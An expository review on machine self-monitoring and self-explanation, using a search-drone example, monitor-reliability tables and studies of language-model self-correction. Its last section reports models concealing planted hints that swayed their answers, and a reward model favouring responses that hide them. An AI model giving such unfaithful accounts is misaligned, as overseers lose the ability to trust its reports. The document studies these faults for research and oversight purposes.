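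The case for reflective architectures must therefore come from engineering. A standard learning agent has a component that selects actions, a critic that scores the results against a fixed standard, and a component that adjusts the agent's behaviour to improve the score. None of them can check whether the standard suits the situation. A reflective architecture adds a layer above them, with models of the agent, its surroundings and its wider goals. In the simplest version, this layer simulates each proposed action and blocks those with bad consequences, so the drone can learn without flying a route that it ends at a cliff. More ambitious versions learn their models from experience, search for different approaches to the task, or convert what they have learned into another form, such as an equation that replaces a slow simulation.

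Such a layer can immediately enforce a new rule, such as a ban on flights over a nesting site, while a planner that learns only from scores would need retraining. Engineers also find a separate layer easier to analyse than one built into the planner. But the layer blocks the right actions only if its simulations are accurate, and designers still lack general methods for learning good models during operation in a complex environment.

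A model is especially useful for acting early. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulation that responds to an error from regulation that responds to the error's cause. A cow's brain triggers heat production if its blood cools, but the cow also senses cold air at its skin and produces heat before its blood temperature drops. Regulation by error always leaves some variation in the outcome, whereas regulation by cause can in principle be perfect. In the self-repair described earlier, the drone responds to an error: it detects that it is using more charge than it predicted, so it has already lost some charge before the repair begins. A drone that measures the wind at the foot of the ridge and simulates the crossing can avoid that loss, provided that its model of wind and battery is right.

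### What the theorems on self-knowledge rule out

Three mathematical results appear to threaten any machine that judges itself. Each has an exact statement that is narrower than its reputation.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to any property of what programs compute, rather than how they are written, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. "Brings the drone home in this simulated valley from every starting point" is one example. To see why, suppose we take a controller that succeeds and add an unrelated computation that must finish before the controller starts. The combined program succeeds only if that computation finishes. An algorithm that could recognise success in every program could therefore also tell which computations finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible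 in 1936.

The theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but engineers need to check only the program they intend to fly. They can also accept a checker that sometimes returns "unknown", or restrict the design until a proof becomes manageable. Suppose the drone flies at 20 metres per second through the air, never goes more than 6 kilometres from base, and always turns back with at least 12 minutes of charge left. If the wind never exceeds 10 metres per second, the drone covers at least 10 metres of ground per second on the way home and arrives within 10 minutes. This proves that the drone will return safely as long as these figures hold, and a program on board could produce and check the proof.

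Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, applies to formal theories that include a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms an algorithm can list. If such a theory is consistent, it cannot prove the arithmetical statement that expresses its own consistency. A drone that acted only on theorems of one such theory could not use that theory to prove that its reasoning will never produce a contradiction, though it could still prove the theorem about returning home. A stronger theory can often prove the weaker one consistent, as standard set theory does for elementary arithmetic. A theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence, since an inconsistent theory can prove every statement, including that one. A consistent theory can also include false assumptions about the world. The assumption that the wind never exceeds 10 metres per second, for example, does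 not contradict arithmetic, but a stronger wind would make it false.

The third result, from the philosophy of physics, is Breuer's (1995) proof in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance affects how they develop. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) attributes the classical result to the observer having fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system. For example, if the drone's memory has eight possible states and the rest of the system has two, the whole has sixteen. Eight memory states cannot label sixteen situations, so at least two must look the same from inside.

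Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, concludes that no observer can perfectly observe all of its own properties. He calls an observation of a yes-or-no property perfect if the observer would answer correctly whatever the state of the thing observed. He also requires that the observer be able to swap the roles of "yes" and "no", since an answer it would give in any case carries no information. Suppose the property is the observer's own perfection. In the swapped state, the observer answers "no, I am not perfect". If that answer is correct, the observer has observed its own state perfectly and should have answered "yes", a contradiction that resembles the liar paradox. Aerts adds that real observers can still be right with high probability.

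A drone rarely needs the kind of knowledge that Breuer and Aerts rule out. To decide whether to turn back, it needs to know its charge to within a few per cent, its position to within a few metres and the approximate wind, and it can ignore almost everything else about its own state. It can also estimate its chance of success from past results, without any knowledge of how it works. If 300 missions chosen at random all succeed, software can calculate with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of such missions fail. Experimenters have measured how well robots' forecasts of their own success match the results.

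### Errors that a self-check cannot see

The statistical estimate holds only for missions like the 300 in the sample, and the proof of safe return holds only if the wind stays below the limit. Both depend on facts about the valley, and an assurance case, the structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, would need separate evidence for those facts. The drone can gather some of that evidence, but its sensors, or the world model it uses to interpret their readings, may be wrong.

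Virgo and colleagues call an agent a "subjective good regulator" if, according to the beliefs attributed to it, the environment always meets the agent's goals, and if those beliefs change consistently as readings arrive. The model behind the beliefs need not match the real environment, so an agent can meet the definition at every step while failing at its task.

Suppose the drone's battery gauge always reads 20 percentage points too high. The readings fall at the expected rate, so a self-check that compares them with the model finds no error until the motors stop with the gauge at 20 per cent. A gauge stuck at 60 per cent is easier to catch, because the model predicts that charge falls during flight. This kind of self-check can detect only errors that produce readings its model rules out. It also misses anything the drone's sensors don't register. If the hiker crossed the pass into the next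 valley, the drone may search every square metre of its assigned area and correctly report full coverage without finding the hiker.

An error that a self-check shares with the controller can make the check much less reliable. Suppose that 10 per cent of missions would fail, and that the check gives either an all-clear or an alarm before each mission. It raises an alarm for 90 per cent of the failures of the kinds it can detect, and for 5 per cent of the missions that would succeed. The table shows the results for 1,000 missions, first if the check can detect every kind of failure, and then if half the failures come from a shared error that it cannot detect.

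| Out of 1,000 missions | Check can see all failures | Check cannot see half the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed, all-clear | 855 | 855 |
| Would fail, all-clear | 10 | 55 |
| Would succeed, alarm | 45 | 45 |
| Would fail, alarm | 90 | 45 |
| Success rate after an all-clear | 98.8% | 94.0% |

A shared error therefore raises the failure rate after an all-clear from 1.2 to 6.0 per cent. The developers may not notice this if they test the check in a simulator built on the drone's own world model, because the simulator will produce only failures that the model can represent. In that case they will measure a detection rate of 90 per cent and promise a success rate of 98.8 per cent, and the shortfall will appear only in the field.

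An all-clear is also less reliable in a harder environment, even if the check detects the same share of failures. If 30 per cent of missions would fail instead of 10 per cent, the success rate after an all-clear is 95.7 per cent when every failure is visible to the check, and 80.1 per cent when half of them are not. A drone that moves from gentle hills to high mountains can therefore give the same confident message when that confidence is much less justified.

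Suppose next that the operators cancel every mission that triggers an alarm. With the better check, the number of failed flights per 1,000 assigned missions falls from 100 to 10. Completed missions also fall, from 900 to 855, or from 90 to 85.5 per cent of those assigned. The check has prevented failures, but it has not helped the drone complete any mission it would otherwise have failed. A report that counted only the missions flown would show the success rate rising from 90 to 98.8 per cent. Operators could bring that rate close to 100 per cent by cancelling all but the easiest searches.

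Cancelling may still be the right policy. It prevents 90 failures but loses 45 successes, so it is worthwhile if the harm from a failed flight is greater than half the value of a completed mission. A crash that destroys the drone probably meets that condition, but an uneventful search that finds nobody may not. With the check that cannot detect half the failures, cancelling prevents only 45 failures, so it is worthwhile only if the harm from a failed flight is greater than the full value of a completed mission.

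The check can increase the number of completed missions only if somebody has an alternative to cancelling. With the better check, 45 of the 135 missions that trigger an alarm would have succeeded anyway, so substitute plans raise the total if they succeed more than a third of the time. If the operator's own plans succeed on 60 per cent of these missions, as in the earlier examples, the total rises to 93.6 per cent of missions assigned. With the weaker check, half the missions that trigger an alarm would have succeeded anyway, so the same substitute plans raise the total to only 90.9 per cent.

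### Checking the checker

If a self-check can be wrong, a designer may want a second program to check it, and then a third to check the second. Aerts considers this regress for observers. A second observer can establish whether the first observes perfectly, because this avoids the self-reference in his proof, but it cannot establish whether it observes perfectly itself. Aerts compares this with formal theories, where a stronger theory can settle whether a weaker one is consistent, but not whether it is consistent itself.

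The regress matters less in engineering than in logic, because a monitor can be useful without being perfect, as long as its errors differ from those of the system it monitors. A copy of the self-check running on the same readings would produce the same results and add nothing. A ground radar tracking the drone could reveal a faulty position sensor, and a separately wired voltmeter could reveal the gauge that reads too high.

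The next table continues the example in which the self-check cannot detect half the failures. Operators fly a mission only if every monitor gives an all-clear. Each monitor raises false alarms on 5 per cent of the missions that would succeed, and these false alarms are independent across monitors. Misses are also independent, except for the half of failures that no monitor can detect.

| Monitors | Failed flights per 1,000 assigned | Completed missions per 1,000 assigned | Success rate after all-clears |
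|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check alone | 55 | 855 | 94.0% |
| Self-check and a second check with the same blind spot | 50.5 | 812 | 94.1% |
| Self-check and two more with the same blind spot | 50 | 772 | 93.9% |
| Self-check and an independent monitor that catches 80 per cent of all failures | 11 | 812 | 98.7% |

The second check with the same blind spot catches 90 per cent of the failures outside that blind spot, yet it hardly changes the result. The third makes the result slightly worse, because it cancels more good missions while the 50 failures in the blind spot still get through. The independent monitor catches only 80 per cent of the failures outside the blind spot, but it also catches 80 per cent of those inside it and restores almost all of the lost reliability. It reduces the number of completed missions by the same amount as the second check.

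Designers can easily overestimate the benefit of a second monitor if they assume it misses failures independently of the first. The self-check and the second check with the same blind spot each miss 55 per cent of failures. Both miss the same failure in about 50 cases out of 100, whereas multiplying the two rates would give about 30. Buying the monitors from different suppliers does not guarantee independence, since both suppliers may use the same map of the valley or the same wind forecast.

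An independent monitor therefore only partly solves the regress. It detects errors that the drone misses, but it misses some too, and the designers have to find out which errors both miss. They can compare the monitors' verdicts with what happened on missions that people let proceed, including some that triggered alarms. When a rescuer reaches the hiker, or a search party finds the hiker in an area that the drone reported clear, that outcome shows whether the mission succeeded, without another program having to judge it.

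## Experiments in which the explanation feeds the machine's own learning

Experiments in which only the machine uses its explanation resemble the comparison between "controller only" and "neither" in the drone study, so they test the part of the claim about performance more directly than any study with an operator. In these experiments, however, a machine that explains its failures usually also gets something else, such as the correct answer, another attempt or more computing time, any of which could raise its score without the explanation.

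### A program that explains its own misunderstandings

Cox had worked on the idea for more than a decade before he proposed SELF. Meta-AQUA, the program he developed with Ashwin Ram, reads short stories and tries to explain any event it classifies as odd or interesting. *Introspective multistrategy learning* (Cox and Ram, 1999) gives the example of a police dog that barks at a rug. Meta-AQUA has learned from an earlier story that dogs bark when they detect contraband, but it filed this explanation under dogs that bark at containers. Because a rug is not a container, the program finds no explanation until the story reveals that the dog has detected drugs under the rug.

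Meta-AQUA then examines a record of its own reasoning to explain why it failed. It first attributes the failure to missing knowledge. When it tries to store the new explanation, it finds the old one already in memory and changes the diagnosis to a filing error. It merges the two explanations and files the result under dogs that bark at hiding places.

Meta-AQUA turns its explanation of a failure into learning goals, then plans the order in which to run its learning algorithms, because they can interfere with one another. For example, one algorithm might delete items with low confidence scores while another raises the scores of items that proved useful. If the deletion runs first, the program loses items it should have kept.

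Cox and Ram gave three versions of the program the same 166 randomly generated stories, divided into six runs. The full version planned its learning as described. A second version also explained its failures, but it assigned a learning algorithm directly to each cause and ran the algorithms in random order. The third did not learn. Each version earned a point for asking a question about an odd or interesting event, another for giving any answer, and a third if the researcher judged the answer correct. The full version averaged 93.67 points per run, the random-order version 76.00 and the version without learning 46.67.

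The full version beat the random-order version in all six runs, by between 4 and 37 points. If the two were equally good, one of them would win all six only about 3 per cent of the time, so the advantage is probably real. Because both versions explained their failures, the difference of 17.67 points measures the benefit of setting goals and planning the order of learning. The further 29.33 points between random-order learning and no learning combine the effect of explanation with the effect of learning at all. Cox and Ram left testing the system without the explanation step to future research.

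Random order is also a weak baseline. A programmer who knows that deletion should come last could fix that order in advance, and the program could follow it without self-explanation. In the run with the most interactions between algorithms, the random-order version made 26 attempts to learn and answered 7 questions correctly, while the full version made 8 attempts and answered 25 correctly. On one story, the random-order version scored below the version that never learned. A machine can thus explain its failure and still make its performance worse by carrying out the repairs in the wrong order.

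### Agents that learn to predict a teacher's explanations

Meta-AQUA's designers wrote its categories of failure by hand. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) instead trained neural networks to produce explanations in words. Their agents learned by reinforcement to find the odd one out among four objects in a simulated room. One object might be the only green one but share each of its other features with another object, so the agent has to compare all four.

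During training, the simulator generated sentences that described the object in front of the agent and, after each choice, explained why the choice was right or wrong. The agent had to choose an object and predict these sentences. It needed no explanations during testing. Agents trained with explanations solved the task more than 90 per cent of the time in both a flat and a three-dimensional environment. Agents trained without them learned part of the task in the flat environment and performed near chance in the three-dimensional one.

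The experiment included good controls for the extra work of predicting sentences, and they clearly showed that the relevant content of the explanations mattered. Agents gained nothing from placebo explanations, which the simulator drew at random from those that could apply to any room. Sentences that fitted the room but ignored what the agent had done helped much less than sentences that responded to its actions. Learning to reconstruct the whole image did not replace the explanations, even though the image provides more information than any sentence. Giving agents the explanations as input did not help either, perhaps because a network can ignore an input more easily than a target it has to predict.

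The content of the explanations came from a simulator that knew the answer. In the hardest task, the agent had three trials to find out which feature earned the reward, and in each trial it could change the colour, shape or texture of one object. A correct choice in the fourth trial earned ten times as much as one in an earlier trial. Agents trained without explanations could not learn this task, while those trained with them achieved high success. But the training explanations named the hidden feature, as in "incorrect, the dimension is shape". The agents never received these sentences as input, so they still had to experiment, but during training they learned from explanations that stated what each experiment should have revealed.

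In another test, Lampinen and colleagues trained agents on objects that were unique in colour, shape and texture, so the agents could use any of the three features to find the reward. Without explanations, the agents mostly learned to use colour. When the teacher's explanations mentioned only shape, or only texture, the agents later followed that feature more than 85 per cent of the time. Explanations that named an irrelevant feature might steer an agent just as effectively, and a machine that wrote its own explanations would have no teacher to prevent this.

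The experiment therefore supports teaching machines with explanations more than self-explanation. The sentences also describe the objects and the rewards, and the training does not require the agent to report what actually led to its choice. Lampinen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which similar training brought no benefit, one on language tasks and another in a simple symbolic environment. They also accept that, with enough data, agents could learn most of the tasks without explanations.

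### A second look at the evidence for a classification

In one example from DARPA's explainable AI programme, the explanation comes from the machine itself. *Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018) starts with a network that identifies bird species, dog breeds or aircraft models. The correct answer is often among such a network's first few guesses. For dogs, the first guess was right 86.9 per cent of the time, and the first five included the correct breed 98.9 per cent of the time.

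Guided Zoom takes the network's top three or five candidates and finds the part of the image that most supports each one. It cuts out that patch, blacks out the centre of the evidence, and repeats the search twice for more patches. A second network, trained on patches from correctly classified training images, then scores how well each patch fits its candidate. The final score combines the two networks' results. In one example, the first network's top candidate is a yellow-throated vireo, but the patches look more like those of a yellow-breasted chat, which is the correct answer.

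Turek's DARPA slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, present the results under the heading "XAI can improve ML performance". The original paper gives slightly different figures for dogs and aircraft.

| Images | First network alone | Guided Zoom in Turek's slides | Guided Zoom in Bargal and colleagues, three candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% | 88.4% |
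| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% | 89.1% |

These gains are modest but useful. Guided Zoom cut the error rate on birds from 17.7 to 15.0 per cent, removing about one error in seven. With a stronger first network and five candidates, accuracy rose from 86.5 to 87.7 per cent on birds and from 89.9 to 90.7 per cent on aircraft.

Guided Zoom also has a second trained network, which it runs nine times per image when it considers three candidates. Two networks often classify better than one, and a close-up shows detail that the full image may lose. Bargal and colleagues did not compare Guided Zoom with a version that gives the second network patches from random places or from the centre of the image. Such a control would show how much of the gain comes from using the explanation to choose the patches. A rival method that zooms repeatedly into one region, without comparing evidence with past cases, scored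 85.3 per cent on birds, between Guided Zoom's 85.0 with three candidates and 85.4 with five. On dogs and aircraft, Guided Zoom scored about one percentage point higher than the rival. The rival uses a different network, so these results do not isolate the effect of the explanation.

Guided Zoom does not learn from its mistakes after training either, so its results are evidence about accuracy but not about how quickly a machine improves.

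### Language models that reflect and try again

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) describes a language-model agent that attempts a task, finds out whether it succeeded and, if it failed, writes a short account in ordinary words of what went wrong. The agent keeps this account in memory and reads it before the next attempt. It completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation within 12 rounds, a success rate 22 percentage points higher than that of a strong baseline agent. With GPT-4 as the underlying model, it solved 91 per cent of the problems in a standard Python programming test, compared with 80 per cent for GPT-4 alone.

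Each retry gives the agent another chance, so it would probably complete more tasks even without reflection. Shinn and colleagues addressed this in a question-answering experiment by giving a control agent the record of its previous attempt but no reflection. Reflection added 8 percentage points over that control. Both agents learned from an answer key whether their answers were right.

They also ran a small factorial experiment on 50 hard Rust programming problems, varying whether the model wrote a reflection and whether it wrote and ran tests of its own code.

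| | No reflection | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 60% | 52% |
| Tests | 60% | 68% |

The score rose only when tests and reflection were combined. Tests alone did not raise it, and reflection alone lowered it. This suggests that an explanation helps a model use evidence of failure but cannot replace that evidence. However, each problem counts for 2 percentage points, so the gain from 60 to 68 per cent is only four problems, too few to rule out chance.

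The evidence of failure also has to be reliable. On a second set of Python problems, about 16 per cent of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with about 1 per cent on the first set. Reflexion scored 77 per cent on the second set, 3 percentage points below GPT-4 alone. The same model wrote the code and the tests, so the tests could miss the model's own errors, as the drone's self-check could.

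In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) then removed the outside signal and asked models to review and revise their answers to school mathematics problems. When they used an answer key to show GPT-3.5 which answers to leave alone, its accuracy rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent. Without the key, it fell to 75.1 per cent after one review and 74.7 after two. GPT-4's accuracy without the key fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 and then to 89.0.

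A short calculation shows why revision is risky for a model that is already good. If a share p of first answers is right, and the review spoils a share b of the right answers and repairs a share f of the wrong ones, accuracy afterwards is:

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f

If a model repairs a fraction f of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction b of its right ones, its accuracy rises only if f/b is greater than p/(1 − p), where p is its initial accuracy. GPT-3.5, at 75.9 per cent, would have to repair wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. For GPT-4, at 95.5 per cent, the ratio would have to exceed 21. If an answer key ensures that the model retries only wrong answers, b is zero and any repair raises accuracy. On a question with five options, a model told after each guess whether it was right could always succeed within five guesses, without any reflection.

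Huang and colleagues also tested whether several copies of a model could correct one another. Copies of GPT-3.5 that read one another's answers and revised their own scored 83.0 per cent with nine responses per problem. A majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2 per cent, so any benefit from discussion was smaller than the benefit of making the same number of independent attempts.

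These results concern models from 2023 that had not been trained to correct themselves. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to do so in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Before this training, a second attempt lowered the model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 52.6 to 41.4 per cent. After it, first attempts scored 60.0 per cent and second attempts 64.4. The trained model corrected itself without outside feedback, so the limit that Huang and colleagues found was not permanent. However, the training rewarded answers that matched a key, and the model rewrote its solutions without having to explain its errors.

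*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a related result on a larger scale. Developers rewarded a model for correct final answers and for following a format, and its accuracy on a mathematics examination rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. During training, the model began to re-examine its own steps without having been shown examples of this. The reward for correct answers produced both changes. The developers did not train a comparison model that received the same reward but could not re-examine its steps, so the experiment does not show how much re-examination contributed to the gain in accuracy.

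In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) trained models to write better reflections on their failures. When a model failed a task, it wrote a reflection and tried again. If the second attempt succeeded, the training rewarded only the words of the reflection. Performance rose by up to 34.7 per cent at writing equations and 18.1 per cent at calling software functions. This is close to a direct test of whether self-explanation helps, although it required an automatic checker to judge every attempt. The models' first attempts, made before any reflection, also improved, so part of the gain came from better general skill at the task.

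A model may not need an explanation to start correcting itself. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed errors either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier output. On average, the 14 models tested failed to correct 64.5 per cent of the errors in their own output, though they could correct the same errors in a user's message. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced these failures by 89.3 per cent. "Wait" contains no information about what went wrong, so it seems to have prompted the models to use an ability they already had. A reflection might sometimes work in the same way.

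### Robots that repair their own plans

A robot gets some outside feedback even without an answer key, because a blocked path stops it. Parashar, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Towards life-long adaptive agents*, tested how an agent can use such feedback. In the video game Minecraft, their agent had a stored plan for walking through an open door to a block of gold. The researchers replaced the door with a glass wall, a material the agent knew nothing about. The agent compared its laser scans with those from its last successful run and identified the parts of the map that differed. It then used reinforcement learning to reach a point from which the rest of the old plan would work, with smaller penalties for actions that made the surroundings more like the original.

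An ordinary learner that started from the point of failure never reached the gold in 1,000 attempts, so the researchers gave this control the intermediate goals as well. The full system still did better, but the comparison measured how highly each learner valued its actions, which is closer to confidence than to the number of missions completed.

A second experiment measured success directly. A simulated arm had to clear cubes from its planned path before it could pick up a drinks can. The full system began to succeed consistently about 750 attempts earlier than the control, which had still not found the shortest solution after 3,000 attempts. The two differed only in the extra reward the full system received for restoring the original scene. The robot derived that reward from a list of differences between two maps, which is a very minimal explanation because it locates the mismatch without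 giving a cause. An engineer could have written a similar reward by hand. Parashar and colleagues also assumed perfect sensors and considered only changes that add new objects.

Three of the same researchers moved to a physical robot in *Using meta-reasoning for incremental repairs in multi-object robot manipulation tasks* (2022). The robot joins parts by following a demonstrated plan. If the plan fails, for example because a part starts upside down, the robot compares the positions of the parts with those in past successes, returns to an earlier step and tries a position that worked before. Repairs failed when the gripper covered the point where the parts should join, or when the arm could not reach the new position. The results are mostly qualitative and do not compare success rates with and without the repair system.

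The repair starts only after a separate check detects a failure. In this check, the robot lifts the assembled parts away, looks at the table, and records a success if it sees no part left there. It might miss a part that had fallen on the floor, and would then have no failure to explain.

*Efficient Recovery Learning using Model Predictive Meta-Reasoning* describes a door-opening robot that discovers in simulation how its current strategy fails, then learns recovery skills for those failures. A monitoring program estimates which skills are improving and directs training to those likely to help most. The reported success rate rose from 71 to 92.4 per cent in simulation and from 75 to 90 per cent on a real robot. The system represents and reasons about its own learning, so it has some self-reflexivity, but it does not need to explain why an attempt failed. The baseline robot had no recovery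 skills, so most of the gain may come simply from having them.

A robot that learned from explanations it had also shared with people would combine both halves of the designers' claim. In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) propose that people validate a robot's explanations before the robot adds them to its knowledge. That validation would be another outside signal. They also list nine typical systems by how they store knowledge. Two are listed as explaining failures, but none is listed as meant to learn from its explanations.

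### The source and speed of the gains

Few of these gains come from explaining alone. The strongest evidence that an explanation's content matters is that irrelevant sentences did not help Lampinen's agents, but a teacher supplied the explanations in that experiment. The programming experiment in *Reflexion* comes closer to self-explanation, but its result depends on four problems. In almost every other case, the machine had access to an answer key, a test, a physical check or a story that gave the right answer, and no control received the same information without explaining. Guided Zoom needed no such information when it classified new images, but its second network had learned from correctly labelled images.

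Some machines improved quickly. In Meta-AQUA's run with the most interactions between learning algorithms, the full version gave its first correct answer at the second story, the random-order version at the tenth, and the version without learning at the twenty-first. The lead is clear but comes from one run, and the full version beat the random-order version because it planned the order of its learning. Lampinen's agents learned to predict explanations much faster than they learned the tasks, and in the flat environment they learned fastest with both kinds of explanation. They still needed many repetitions of similar sentences, whereas a person can learn from one.

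The best evidence for rapid improvement comes from language models. In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a model reads the record of several attempts with their scores and error messages, diagnoses the problems in words, and rewrites the system's instructions. This method outperformed a standard reinforcement-learning method by up to 20 per cent and used up to 35 times fewer attempts. Explanation plausibly contributed to the speed, because a written diagnosis can identify the faulty step, which a single number does not. But the two methods also differ in that GEPA changes the instructions and can draw on error messages, whereas the reinforcement-learning method adjusts the model's internal weights from scores.

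GEPA also depends on tasks that a computer can score within seconds. A drone that searches the wrong valley for a missing hiker may get no feedback until somebody finds the hiker.

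## Tests of whether a system's account of itself is true

The learning experiments measured whether explanations raised a machine's score, not whether they were true, and a false diagnosis can still lead to a useful second attempt. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation gives the actual causes of the behaviour. Neither a trust score nor a success rate can measure it. Suppose the search drone leaves the ridge because its planner relied on an old forecast of strong wind, but its message gives the reason as gusts measured on the spot. The operator may trust the drone more because it seems to respond to its surroundings, and engineers may recalibrate the wind sensor while the forecast stays out of date. The mission may still succeed if the hiker is by the river, and a mission with an accurate explanation may fail.

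### Explanations from the mechanism and explanations after the fact

Some planners store their goals and beliefs in a form that other software can read. The drone's planner might store the goal of covering the most promising ground, the belief that the wind on the ridge is 15 metres per second, and a rule against routes that leave less than 12 minutes of charge. An explainer can copy out the goal, the belief and the rule that eliminated the ridge route. Testers can check the explanation by changing the stored wind speed to 5 metres per second and rerunning the planner. If the planner still avoids the ridge, the wind was not the deciding factor.

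An explanation can correctly report why a system made a decision even if the decision was based on false information. Suppose a planner turns back because its figure for the wind in a valley is 15 metres per second. That is still the reason it turned back if the real wind is 4 metres per second, and engineers need to know it to find the error.

Language models have no comparable list of goals and beliefs to copy. In a partial remedy that *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits to Lyu and colleagues, the model translates a question into a program, which is then run to get the answer. The program is the procedure that produced the answer, but it does not show why the model wrote that program instead of another. Young adds that the method fails for open-ended questions that nobody can translate into symbols.

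An after-the-fact explanation comes from a process that did not make the decision. A language model could read the drone's flight log and write a likely reason for the turn. It might guess correctly, but nothing ensures that its explanation matches what the planner computed. The same problem arises when a language model explains its own answer afterward, because it generates the explanation as new text that fits the question and the answer.

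A "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, is harder to classify. The model reads this text as it writes the rest, so the text can help produce the answer. But factors that the text doesn't mention can also influence the answer.

### Changing an input and reading the explanation

Turpin and colleagues introduced the main test of systems' accounts of themselves in 2023. Researchers add a cue that changes the model's answer, then check whether its explanation mentions the cue. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, give the example of a question about which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. Without a cue, the model correctly answers "Mississippian". When the researchers add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "Hohokam", the model switches. They keep only the questions on which the model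 switches to the suggested answer, and a second language model judges whether the reasoning says that the cue changed the answer. One response says that the professor's choice deserves respect, while another claims that the Hohokam were known for temple mounds and never mentions the professor.

Chua and Evans found that models changed 1 to 5 per cent of their answers without any cue, while the cues changed about 10 to 30 per cent. A few of the explanations that omit the cue may therefore be truthful.

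Turpin and colleagues tested models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. According to Young, cues such as a suggested answer systematically shifted the models' answers, but their explanations did not mention the cues. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) then tested reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, by inserting six types of hint into multiple-choice questions. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Explanations that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it.

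| Study | Model | Cue | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | Professor's opinion | 7% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | Professor's opinion | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | All models tested | User asks "Are you sure?" | Near 0% |
| Chen and colleagues, as Young reports | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Six types of hint | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues, as Young reports | DeepSeek-R1 | Six types of hint | 39% |
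| Young | DeepSeek-R1 | Five types of written hint | 74.8% |

Reasoning models were clearly more faithful than non-reasoning models in Chua and Evans's comparison, but three studies report different faithfulness rates for DeepSeek-R1. To explain the differences, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues, that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and that the model may have changed. Different judging methods also give different rates for the same responses. Young tested 12 open-weight models and collected 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. One judge classified 69.7 per cent of the explanations as faithful. A procedure that first searched for key phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of judges classified 82.6 per cent as faithful. For hints that cited a professor, the two methods gave 53.9 and 97.3 per cent,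 presumably because a response can mention the professor without acknowledging that the model followed the advice.

Rates also varied between models, from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and were not strongly related to model size. A designer therefore cannot assume that a larger model will give a more faithful account, or that one model's rate applies to another.

An operator who sees only a model's final answer may not learn that a hint influenced it. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its reasoning and in none of its answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but final answers are also much shorter, so brevity may explain some of the omissions.

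Training may encourage such omissions. Chua and Evans had no access to the reward models that developers use to imitate human preferences, so they used GPT-4o to score pairs of responses instead. It gave higher scores to the responses that hid the cue. They did not test whether people have the same preference. If people do, training on their approval would reward convincing accounts over true ones.

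Planted cues are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes similar failures with ordinary questions. Some models showed consistent biases that their reasoning never mentioned, and some used plainly illogical shortcuts to reach an answer. Reasoning models did so too, though less often than others.

### What an omission proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can omit a cause and still be accurate about the causes it includes. Any short account of a large computation must leave something out. They first ran the usual test on three small models, and it classified at least 80 per cent of the explanations as unfaithful. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots and counted it as contributing to the answer if the answer changed. In many of the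 settings, more than 20 per cent of the explanations classified as unfaithful had contributed to the answer, and in one setting up to 60 per cent had.

Researchers also gave a model the original question without the hint, together with the reasoning it had written when the hint was present. The model became more likely to give the hinted answer, even when that reasoning did not mention the hint. The reasoning therefore carried part of the hint's influence and was not just a justification added to a finished decision.

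This is good evidence that the reasoning helped produce the answer, but weaker evidence that it informs readers, who still would not learn that the professor's opinion was decisive. Zaman and Srivastava's repeated sampling has the same limitation. With the professor cue, one model had almost a 90 per cent chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. If the chance were the same for every question and attempt, a single explanation would mention it only about 13 per cent of the time. With two less conspicuous kinds of cue, extra attempts hardly increased the small models' chance of mentioning the hint. The study's automatic judge was also poor at recognising mentions, although stricter checks did not change the main conclusions.

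An incomplete account can still expose a fault. Suppose the drone reports that crossing the ridge will take 40 per cent of its charge, without mentioning the old forecast behind that figure. An engineer who knows that the crossing usually takes 20 per cent can see that something is wrong and look for the cause. Young's review separates the strict requirement that reasoning mirror the model's computation from the weaker requirement that it correlate with the behaviour a monitor is looking for, and the engineer needs only the weaker one.

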